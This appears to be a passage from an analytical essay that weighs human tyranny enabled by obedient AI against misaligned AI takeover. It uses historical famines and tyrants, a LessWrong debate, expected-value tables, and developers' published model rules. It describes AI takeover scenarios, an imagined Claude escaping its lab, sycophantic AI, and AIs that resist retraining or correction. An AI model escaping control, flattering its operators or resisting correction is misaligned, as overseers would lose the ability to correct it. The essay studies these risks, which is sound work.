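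In 1958, Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise China within a few years. It forced peasants into huge collective farms and led to the largest famine in history. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) reports that specialist demographers' estimates range from 18 to 32.5 million deaths. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates at least 45 million, which *Tombstone*, in the London Review of Books, calls 10 million higher than most experts' estimates but "not preposterous". China had about 650 million people, so these estimates imply that about 3% to 7% of the population died.

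Much of the disagreement is about how many people would have died anyway. In a population of 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per 1,000 a year lowers a four-year count of excess deaths by about 2.6 million. Dikötter assumes a normal rate of 10 per 1,000. Ó Gráda finds this implausibly low, because the rate was probably about 25 just after the revolution of 1949. Raising the assumed rate from 10 to 15 would cut the total by 13 million.

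King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. His agents took hostages and killed or mutilated people to make villages collect rubber. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the death toll range from around one million to more than ten million.

| Regime | Deaths | Share of population | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge, 1975–1979 | 1.7–2 million | 21–25% | Ideology, carried out through execution, forced labour and hunger |
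| China in the Great Leap famine | 18–45 million | 3–7% | Reckless policy, false reports and coercion |
| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | About 1 million to over 10 million | Unknown, perhaps as much as half | Greed |

Greenblatt estimates that about half of all people would die in an AI takeover, roughly twice the share of Cambodia's population that died under the Khmer Rouge. But all three regimes needed workers, and none ruled the whole world.

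### Malice, greed and incompetence

The Great Leap famine matters most for predicting how an AI-equipped ruler would treat people, because a ruler with a superintelligent adviser might have avoided it. Local officials competed to report record harvests. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the government one year claimed 375 million tons of grain when farmers had produced only about 200 million. If the state had demanded 30% of the claimed harvest, it would have taken 112.5 million tons, or about 56% of what farmers had actually produced.

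Ó Gráda thinks Dikötter's account can plausibly be read as showing that leaders in Beijing were slow to grasp how bad the famine was. He also stresses that China was already one of the poorest countries, which left little room for mistakes. Bad weather may have contributed, though researchers disagree about how much. Liu Shaoqi, one of Mao's deputies, repeated a peasant saying that the famine was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. Dikötter puts the man-made share at 95%, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Mao's Great Famine*.

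"Man-made" covers both blunders and murder. Dikötter attributes at least 2.5 million deaths, about 6% of his total, to beatings, torture or summary execution. Ó Gráda finds Dikötter's stories of local terror compelling but calls the figure a weakly supported guess. If it is roughly right, hunger killed far more people than violence did. But the two are hard to separate, because violence kept people where the food had run out. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* describes party officials beating people to death for trying to escape to the cities or on suspicion of hiding grain.

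City dwellers were much more likely to survive. In Anhui, the worst-hit province, the urban death rate rose to 3.6 times its earlier level, and the rural rate to almost eight times. The peasants who grew the food had almost no influence over who ate it. Better information would have helped only if Mao had wanted to hear it. He had a chance to learn the truth sooner in 1959, when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap, but Mao purged him. Officials lied to Mao partly because he punished people who told him the truth.

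### Who becomes a tyrant

An AI-equipped ruler would not be a person picked at random, and Althaus and Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that malevolent people often rise to power. They focus on the dark tetrad, which consists of narcissism, Machiavellianism (manipulativeness), psychopathy (callousness) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). Davidson also expects the first three, known as the dark triad, in anyone who seized the world.

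All four traits come in degrees, and mild forms are common. Althaus and Baumann worry about people who score very high on at least some of them. They include Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Pol Pot and Saddam Hussein in this group. Stalin, for example, gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims and repeatedly turned against old friends.

They expect such people to be overrepresented among rulers because narcissists and Machiavellians want power more than most people do, and because ruthlessness helps in getting it, especially during revolutions, when anyone unwilling to betray or kill is at a disadvantage. A hereditary king, by contrast, is about as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. Someone who used an AI to take over the world would have come to power more like a revolutionary than like a king.

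The measured evidence is much weaker than the argument. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) assessed 203 managers and executives and found that eight, or about 4%, scored above the usual cut-off for psychopathy. People often contrast this with about 1% of the general population. But with only eight cases, the true share among such managers could be from 2% to 8%, and the companies had chosen which managers to put forward.

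Larger reviews find small effects. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva et al., 2015) found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, and *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) found one of only about 0.07 for psychopathy. Even small correlations can matter at the very top, though. If these held all the way up and the traits followed bell curves, a person who had risen above a million others would have about a 6% chance of being among the most narcissistic 1% of people and about a 2.4% chance of being among the most psychopathic 1%. The studies mostly covered offices and small groups, and a coup may favour ruthlessness much more than a promotion does.

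Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. Some of their evidence that Mao enjoyed torture comes from Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography, which Ó Gráda calls controversial. Althaus and Baumann also list autocrats who treated their people comparatively well, including Atatürk, Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew.

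A ruler can be terrible without any of these traits. A fanatic, for example, may be generous, loyal and willing to die for his cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics, who combine absolute certainty with hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means, drove eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. By its count, fanatical movements and regimes caused 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period, and non-fanatical actors caused 16%. The count depends on debatable judgements about which regimes were fanatical, and it leaves out accidental famines. The paper also estimates, very roughly, that 6–12% of people alive today hold fanatical views. *What is malevolence* points out that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions, so a ruler could be both malevolent and fanatical.

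### Herd's argument that security improves people

In 2026, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated on LessWrong what would happen if a powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. They revised their statements in response to each other for about ten rounds over a month and still disagreed. Both would prefer that nobody build such an AI, but Herd thinks giving one person control of it may be less dangerous than giving everyone an AI that can invent new weapons.

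He thinks rulers have been cruel mostly because it helped them get something they wanted, such as rubber from the Congo or land from Native Americans. Many also feared that if they lost power, their enemies would torture them and their families. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear and no need to take anything from his subjects. Such a ruler could make everyone rich just by ordering it, and would still be almost as rich as before.

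Herd names bad information as the second cause of suffering. He cites a Soviet party boss who assured Khrushchev that his region could triple its meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in the following years. A superintelligent adviser would have known that the plan could not work and would have had no career reason to hide that.

How a ruler with secure power treats people would depend on his own character. Herd calls people basically good if they wish others well more than they wish them ill, and he thinks the vast majority qualify, including most psychopaths. Even slight goodwill could then have large effects, because generosity would take so little of the ruler's resources. Herd also argues that competition for power makes people worse, but that secure power "probably purifies" them, because people grow when they feel safe and hear honest criticism. He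 expects that a ruler who spent centuries talking to a wise AI and to other people would come to want roughly what everyone else wants, with some resources set aside for his own projects.

Herd puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90–99%, and the chance of truly horrible ones at 1–10%. He says his uncertainty is large and that he found almost no earlier analysis to draw on. His knowledge of Russian serfdom, his main historical example, comes entirely from asking AI models.

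These figures describe where the ruler ends up after a long time. Herd accepts that the first years or decades could be rough, and in the comment mentioned earlier he imagined a god-tyrant killing most people before rebuilding. Someone alive at the takeover might therefore never see the good outcome.

Even a person who accepts Herd's figures might not want such a ruler. On the scale used earlier, suppose the ruler's good outcomes are worth 90 and his horrible ones, which involve mass torture, are worth −100. The expected value is then between 71 and 88, far above the 35 in the earlier example. But for someone who would risk endless torture only if the chance of a good life were at least 99%, torture is worth −9,900. With a 1% chance of torture, the expected value is 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 9,900, or about −10, which is worse than extinction. With a 10% chance, it is −909.

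### Cousin_it's argument that power brings abuse

Cousin_it thinks history already shows how a ruler with secure power would treat people, since rulers have usually treated people worse when those people had less power over them. Cousin_it's best example is Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. His character was the same in both countries, but only the Belgians could make trouble for him.

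Herd can reply that Leopold wanted rubber and that an AI-equipped ruler would not. Cousin_it anticipates this and thinks it makes things worse, since a ruler who doesn't need people has no reason to keep them. Even a ruler with resources to spare for his favourite creatures might prefer to design new ones, or keep a few people and discard the rest.

A well-meaning ruler could also do great harm. He might force gay people into conversion therapy or try to remake everyone according to his ideology, and nobody could stop him. Cousin_it does not expect the AI to talk the ruler out of it, because rulers want AIs that obey without arguing. If he heard only agreement, he might gradually come to see other people as less important or less real.

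Herd admits that present AI systems are highly sycophantic. He expects a superintelligence to flatter its owner only if asked, and he thinks the kind of person who seizes power would probably not ask, because asking would be an act of weakness. That claim about people who seize power is doubtful. Mao was one, and he purged Peng Dehuai for telling him the truth. Herd himself notes that powerful people tend to collect flatterers, avoid anyone who raises painful questions and cling to bad decisions.

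Herd and Cousin_it also use different standards. The outcomes Herd considers good are mostly good in terms of survival and suffering, while Cousin_it also worries about what people could do if the ruler stopped being kind. When a reader suggested that a dictator would still care what people thought of him, Herd agreed, and added that the ruler could have his AI make everyone admire him, which "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". By this report's measures, that would destroy people's influence and any right to their own opinions, even if nobody suffered.

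### Comfort without moral progress

Several readers doubted that security would make a ruler better. One argued that moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant experiences, and that people who can always distract themselves have little reason to examine their lives. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, never faces a challenge he didn't choose, and never matures unless he asks to. Nobody would expect him to become a wise adult, and it is unclear why a forty-year-old in the same position would do much better.

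Herd answers that a ruler has centuries to change his mind and needs to do so only once. The same reader replied that the ruler might make some other irreversible choice first. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he asks his AI to help him become wiser, and a 3 in 10,000 chance that he gives an order that rules this out, such as changing his own mind so that he never doubts himself again. The chance that the wise request comes first is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, however long he lives. More time helps only if he is unlikely to give such an order.

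Herd later said that his argument does not need anyone's values to change, because an average person's existing goodwill would be enough. This claim is safer, but it offers much less hope about rulers who start out bad. According to Althaus and Baumann, dark traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic, and psychologists have no established treatment for them. A fanatical ruler who believes that heretics deserve torment will not become gentler because he is safe and rich. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics resist reflection, and that some might still endorse their values however much they reflected.

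Another critic objected to the idea that cruelty is less serious when it has a purpose. A mugger also has a motive other than sadism, the critic argued, yet most people with the same opportunity don't rob anyone. Somebody who would ruin a stranger's life for a small gain is an ordinary bad person, and removing the gain doesn't make him good. Herd answered that the ruler doesn't need to be good, because people will still do well if he has slightly more empathy than sadism and loses nothing by helping them. This reply works only if the ruler cares at least a little about strangers.

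### Experiments on power

Psychologists have tested how power affects people, but only with small amounts of it. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues made some participants leaders, who divided real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose options that increased their own earnings but shrank the group's total. Those with more followers and more freedom to choose did this more often. Leaders who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. This favours cousin_it's view, particularly as the leaders had no rivals to fear.

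Other experiments support Herd. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead (2010), in *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power*, found that leaders mostly acted in their group's interest. But leaders who had a strong desire to dominate and whose position was insecure withheld useful information from the group and excluded its most skilled members, who might have replaced them. In *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009), Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen found that powerful people became more aggressive when they felt incompetent, and that boosting their self-worth removed the effect. A ruler equipped with AI might feel safe from rivals, but he might also feel incompetent because the AI would be far more capable than he was.

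*Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not* (Cislak et al., 2018) may explain why the results conflict. It distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life. People with more power over others were more aggressive and exploitative, while people with more personal control were less so. High positions usually bring both. Herd's ruler would have as much of each as anyone could have, and the research cannot show which would matter more.

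None of these experiments comes close to the situation of a ruler with secure power. The participants had power over a few people, for small stakes such as a few dollars each. They knew that a researcher was watching, and they would return to ordinary life afterwards.

### Rulers with little to fear

Some rulers had fewer rivals than most, and their behaviour varied. Octavian, later the emperor Augustus, had hundreds of prominent Romans killed while he was fighting for power. After beating his last serious rival in 31 BC, he ruled for over 40 years and was much milder, sometimes sparing people who plotted against him. This is roughly what Herd would predict. But the philosopher Seneca refused to call it mercy when a man had merely grown tired of cruelty. Augustus also still needed his soldiers and the goodwill of the Roman upper class.

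Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until 2006, is a much less encouraging case. Natural gas paid for his government, and he had no serious challenger for most of his rule. He renamed January after himself and April after his mother, and in 2005 he ordered the closure of hospitals outside the capital, although he had the money to keep them open. His rule does not fit Herd's joke that people might have to celebrate their ruler's festival every year but would otherwise live well.

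A ruler whose power is secure can still feel threatened. By the early 1950s nobody in the Soviet Union could openly challenge Stalin, yet he had a group of leading doctors arrested for an invented plot to murder Soviet leaders. An AI-equipped ruler could also see enemies everywhere. He would have one reasonable fear that Stalin did not have, because he could never be quite certain that his AI was loyal.

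### Two changes at once

These cases are weak evidence about how a ruler with an obedient AI would behave. Rivals tend to make rulers more brutal, while dependence on other people restrains them, and an obedient AI could remove both pressures. Many past rulers partly escaped one of them, but none fully escaped both, so nobody has observed the combined effect.

Herd uses this gap to argue that past cruelty is a poor guide to the future, but it also makes past kindness a poor guide, which limits his argument. A king who fed his people during a famine may have cared about them or wanted to prevent a revolt, and if he burned a rebellious village, he may have enjoyed it or been frightened. Only a ruler's wishes would matter once he had an obedient AI, but his past actions also reflect his circumstances.

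The most informative acts are therefore the ones that gained a ruler nothing. After a group of men tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, he had their executions filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister and not a very reliable witness, said Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. The executions may have frightened other plotters, but rewatching the film did not. On the other side, Herd observes that powerful people usually look after their pets and children. But Hitler was also fond of his dog, so a ruler's affection for those close to him is a poor guide to how he would treat eight billion strangers.

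## Whether fear of tyranny is a reason to accept misaligned AI

Someone who has read about Stalin or Niyazov might reasonably want no human ever to command a superintelligence. A few people conclude from this that humanity should worry less about losing control of AI. Others want a well-meaning AI to govern, or fear that AI safety measures would give governments too much power. These views sound similar, but a person can hold either of them and still reject a misaligned AI.

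### Who makes the argument

Some of the plainest statements that extinction could be better than tyranny come from LessWrong readers of Davidson's note on human takeover. One wrote that "AI extinction can be preferable to some humans taking over", provided those humans would inflict severe suffering. In a similar comment, a reader wrote that, compared with the values many people have, "death can be pretty good". Both comments are about torture or something close to it, and neither suggests building a misaligned AI.

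Another reader thought that a future Claude that escaped its lab to save the animals would leave humanity better off than "your median power hungry human" with an obedient superintelligence. This imagined Claude is misaligned, because Anthropic would not want it to escape, but its values are fairly decent. The reader concluded that companies should guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more closely, because anyone able to steal them from a large company would probably be a bad person to control a superintelligence. Better security would also reduce the risk of AI takeover, so people who think AI takeover would be worse than human tyranny can support it too.

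Some people would prefer to be governed by an AI that has good values and takes orders from nobody. The commenter who asked Claude about serving as a guardian said they mutter "Claude for President" when frustrated with government. They proposed giving the AI a fixed term of office, after which people could choose a different model or end the arrangement. Another person in the same exchange preferred an AI that could not change, because they doubted that one that kept learning would stay trustworthy. Both want an AI whose values people have checked, which is possible only if alignment succeeds.

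The admirer of Claude also worried about what governments might do to control dangerous technology: "Anything remotely adequate seems like a dystopian totalitarian surveillance state." The admirer proposed instead that people let each other's AI systems scan their computers for signs of weapons of mass destruction and report only what passed an agreed threshold. The worry about surveillance is an objection to one way of making AI safe, and a person who shares it can still work on alignment.

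One reader said that arguments like Davidson's made effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, sound "a lot less crazy". A critic of the movement replied that accelerationists don't favour AI takeover, because "they refuse to even think about AI takeover". The critic claimed that they used to fear AI safety advocates would trap everyone in a stagnant "woke dystopia", and now fear that China will trap everyone in a communist one.

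Fear of a foreign tyrant may have the most practical influence, because it can affect how carefully governments and companies build AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that reasoning similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. These officials would accept a higher chance of misaligned AI even though they don't want it.

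Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead of China, partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. He also thought a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues call his fear of totalitarianism reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator at home. They add that a race would leave less time for safety research and could provoke China into racing, which it does not appear to be doing now.

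### Why ranking the two outcomes is not enough

Someone who is convinced that tyranny would be worse than a misaligned AI need not prefer the misaligned AI to human control, because human control may not end in tyranny. People might keep obedient AI under elected governments and courts, or spread it among so many owners that none could dominate the rest. The choice is therefore between a misaligned AI and human control that could turn out well or badly.

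Suppose a good future under human control scores 100, a future under misaligned AI scores 0 and tyranny scores *T*. If human control ends in tyranny with probability *q*, its expected score is 100(1 − *q*) + *qT*. Accepting the misaligned AI is better only if that score is below 0, which requires *T* to be below −100(1 − *q*)/*q*.

If human control ends in tyranny half the time, accepting misaligned AI is better only if tyranny scores below −100, which would put tyranny further below misaligned AI than a good future is above it. If human control ends in tyranny 90% of the time, tyranny only has to score below about −11. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a misaligned AI that scores 40, the earlier figure for an AI that kills half of humanity and leaves the rest in comfort.

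| Chance that human control ends in tyranny | Tyranny must score below (misaligned AI worth 0) | Tyranny must score below (misaligned AI worth 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −900 | −500 |
| 50% | −100 | −20 |
| 90% | −11 | 33 |
| 99% | −1 | 39 |

In the earlier examples, life under a tyrant is worth 35, or 15 if the torture is worse. If misaligned AI is worth 0, neither tyrant is bad enough to justify accepting it, however likely tyranny is. If misaligned AI is worth 40 and tyranny is 90% likely, the worse tyrant is bad enough to justify accepting it, and the other is nearly bad enough.

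People who give torture enormous weight can reach a different answer. If a good life is worth 100, someone who would risk endless torture only for a 99% chance of a good life values the torture at −9,900. If this person thinks one tyrant in ten would torture everyone and the rest would run ordinary dictatorships worth 50, the expected value of tyranny is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 9,900, or −945. Even a 10% chance of tyranny would be slightly too high for this person. This calculation assumes that a misaligned AI would never torture anyone.

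The result therefore depends mostly on the chance of tyranny, how much worse than death the worst tyrannies are, and whether a misaligned AI would spare people. The calculation holds the chance of tyranny fixed, although people can change it. If tyranny scores −100, lowering its probability from 50% to 40% raises the expected score of human control from 0 to 20. The calculation also leaves out the option of not building such an AI, at least for now, which both Herd and cousin_it would prefer.

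The philosopher Simon Friederich gives a reason to expect the chance of tyranny to be high in the long run. He thinks the danger from misaligned AI is greatest during the transition to very capable systems, and that it mostly disappears if developers learn how to align them. The danger from obedient AI lasts as long as the AI exists, because its first operators may be kind but can change, and will eventually be replaced. If the chance of a tyrant seizing control is 1% a year, it reaches 50% after 69 years and 90% after about 230. This simple calculation leaves out the value of the good years before then, which people could also use to reduce the annual risk.

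The officials in the "Better dead than Red" example face a slightly different calculation, because racing would change the odds of both outcomes. Suppose racing turns some good futures into misaligned AI and some tyrannies into good futures. If tyranny scores 35, racing is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of tyranny by at least about 1.5 percentage points for each point it adds to the risk of misaligned AI. If tyranny scores −100, it has to cut that risk by only half a point. An official who pictures the rival as a torturer will therefore accept about three times as much risk of misalignment as one who expects an ordinary dictatorship.

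### Worlds where alignment barely succeeds or barely fails

One of Davidson's readers said that anyone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average world under human control with the average world under AI control. Another reader argued that extra work changes the outcome only if alignment is neither so easy that developers would solve it anyway nor so hard that they would almost certainly fail even with help. That reader would instead compare "the average world where we just barely didn't solve alignment" with the average world where people just barely did.

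An AI that developers almost managed to align is more likely to keep some human values than one they got completely wrong. Davidson's view that a takeover is mainly evidence of failed corrigibility also supports this. Suppose human control has a 20% chance of tyranny, which scores −100, and otherwise leads to an outcome that scores 100, so its expected value is 60. Succeeding at alignment is then worth 60 points if failure would have produced an AI worth 0, but only 20 if it would have produced one worth 40. If the argument is right, alignment work is less valuable but not harmful, unless the nearly aligned AI would be better than human control. The reader who made the argument also noted that alignment work might improve the AIs that do take over, which would restore some of its value.

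*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* gives a reason to doubt that a near miss on alignment would go well. It assumes that nobody halts AI development worldwide and that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, yet it predicts that most biological humans would die 10 to 80 years later. They might die out gradually, or become software without clearly having agreed to it. Someone who doesn't mind such changes could still rate this future fairly high, unless they want their grandchildren to live ordinary human lives.

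An AI that is only just aligned also has its problems, since it might install a ruler and then turn on him. Barely aligned and barely misaligned AI therefore differ less than the usual picture of a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer suggests, partly because the barely aligned AI is worse than the friendly one.

### When making AI obedient helps a tyrant

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the chance of successful alignment and the chance of tyranny, which we have so far treated as separate, are connected. A misaligned AI might take over, but they think probably no human can be trusted with the power that an aligned AI gives its operators. Developers therefore seem to face a dilemma, because work that reduces one danger increases the other.

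Suppose a new technique raises the chance that humans keep control of AI from 50% to 70%. Suppose it also makes AI easier to direct, which raises the chance that human control ends in tyranny from 20% to 40%. If human control without tyranny scores 100, misaligned AI scores 0 and tyranny scores −100, the expected score falls from 0.5 × 60 = 30 to 0.7 × 20 = 14, so the technique does more harm than good. If tyranny instead scores 35, the expected score rises from about 44 to about 52. Whether the technique looks helpful or harmful therefore depends on how bad people think tyranny would be.

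Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the dilemma can be escaped, partly because alignment always means alignment with somebody. An AI aligned with a dictator can ignore everyone else, but one aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would take all of their interests into account.

Alignment comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power, but not enough to carry out someone's long plan for a coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a partially aligned AI might also cause both kinds of harm, by following one catastrophic order and still taking over later.

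They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AI shares its operators' present goals and keeps them even if the operators change their minds, while a dynamically aligned AI changes its goals along with theirs. A president who became a dictator after ten years in office would find the dynamic AI much more useful, because the static one would still have the goals he had as a democrat. But if people gave a static AI bad goals by mistake, they would also struggle to change them.

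These distinctions show that safer kinds of alignment are possible, but not that developers will choose them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find the trade-off plausible for the techniques developers actually use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model to be honest and harmless, but somebody else can use the same method to train one to obey a warlord. A variant called constitutional AI, in which a language model supplies most of the feedback, has the same problem. Its inventors acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

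Representation engineering is more direct because researchers strengthen or weaken patterns in a model's internal activity, much as OpenAI's team did with the "toxic persona". This can make a model more honest, but it could also make it less honest or more inclined to seek power.

How much these techniques help a would-be tyrant depends on his access to the model. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to trick it into misbehaving. Retraining it requires more access, and changing its internal activity usually requires the weights. A company's own designers have all of this access, and a government could force them to cooperate. Publishing the weights gives everyone that access, which makes misuse easier but also makes it harder for one group to monopolise AI.

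Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some safety research largely avoids the trade-off. Work on robustness, for example, makes a model behave consistently even when given strange or hostile inputs. This makes the model harder to trick without giving its owner a new way to direct it. They also see promise in AI control, which aims to keep people safe even if an AI is trying to cause harm.

They expect rules and institutions to help even more often. Less racing between companies or countries, independent risk assessments and clear liability for harm could reduce both dangers. Other policies might reduce one danger but increase the other. For example, merging all advanced AI work into a single national project might end a race between companies but would give enormous power to whoever ran the project.

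Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about misuse but do not recommend giving up on alignment. They say alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases the risk of misuse, depending on how much it changes that risk and the risk of misalignment. Their argument is a reason for developers to be careful about which kinds of obedience they build into AI, but it does not support leaving AI misaligned.

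### Friederich's AI that obeys nobody

Friederich doubts that laws alone can make obedient AI safe. A democracy could let only elected leaders use its most powerful AI and limit how they used it. But if the AI always did what its operator wanted, it would not resist a leader who ignored those limits. He compares such an AI to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the law.

He therefore suggests that democracies should not bind AI to its operators' intentions at all. Instead, they would build systems that care about human rights and welfare, resist capture by any individual, and become part of society over several generations. He models these systems partly on universities and constitutional courts, which serve the public without taking daily orders from whoever is in office. He calls this arrangement symbiotic and proposes it tentatively.

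Friederich describes such an AI as unaligned because it does not try to do what its operators want. But it is not misaligned in the sense used here, because its makers would have intended it to be independent. They would still have to give it the right values, which is the part of alignment people worry about most. A constitutional court works partly because other people can appoint new judges or amend the constitution. If an AI with slightly bad values resisted everyone who tried to change it, people would have no way to correct it, even though they had escaped the tyrant.

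### What developers tell their models

AI companies have begun to publish rules about both dangers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. The most catastrophic outcomes it lists include both a global takeover by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's and an illegitimate seizure of power by humans using AI, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself". It forbids Claude to help with either, whoever asks, but does not say which would be worse.

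Claude has to judge which gains in power are legitimate. Under its constitution, it is meant to consider whether people are gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. By these criteria, a party can legitimately gain power by winning an election, but not by making military AI secretly loyal to it.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, calls the treatment of conscientious objection the most striking feature of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

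Askell and colleagues say that Claude may object to an order and refuse to carry it out, but may not lie, sabotage the work, escape, or resist being retrained or shut down. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that Anthropic itself is guilty of extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive, but even then it should not resist correction.

OpenAI's rules also address both tyranny and misaligned AI. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used to erode participation in civic life, and that humanity should control how AI is used. The Model Spec tells the models not to pursue self-preservation or extra resources as goals of their own.

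### Refusing a coup without resisting correction

The case for an AI that can refuse orders but does not resist being changed is that developers cannot yet be sure they have given it good values. The table compares this AI with one that always obeys and one that resists all attempts to change it.

| Type of AI | If a would-be tyrant orders a coup | If the AI's own values turn out to be bad |
|---|---|---|
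| Obeys every order | It helps him | People can correct it |
| Refuses to help with coups but accepts correction | It refuses, unless he can retrain it | People can correct it |
| Refuses to help with coups and resists correction | It refuses | People cannot correct it |

The AI in the middle row has a weakness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that an AI that people can correct is also one that they can repurpose. A tyrant who controlled its training could remove its refusal to help with coups, then give the order again. They suggest studying whether an AI's tendency to protect its goals, usually a reason to fear takeover, could make it harder to misuse. But an AI that held on to its refusal more firmly might also be harder to correct when its goals were mistaken.

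An AI's refusal to help a tyrant may be worth having even if he can remove it by retraining the model. He would have to find people able to do the retraining, keep them quiet and test whether it had worked. Each step takes time and gives somebody a chance to refuse or to warn others. If two separate groups had to approve any retraining, he would need to win over both. None of this helps once he has full control of the weights and a loyal technical staff, so the protection is strongest before a coup.

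Critics doubt that a company can restrain itself this way. Lawfare objects that a real constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and that Anthropic's document does not set out to do this. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and people will find mistakes in it. That is sensible, but if the document stays easy to amend, Anthropic could remove the rule against helping the company seize power. A University of Oxford commentary criticizes the constitution for leaving out international human rights standards and calls for effective backstops.

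Outsiders could provide some of these backstops by testing a model before release and after each retraining. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that such tests cover misuse by the company's own designers and people who have stolen the weights, as well as ordinary users.
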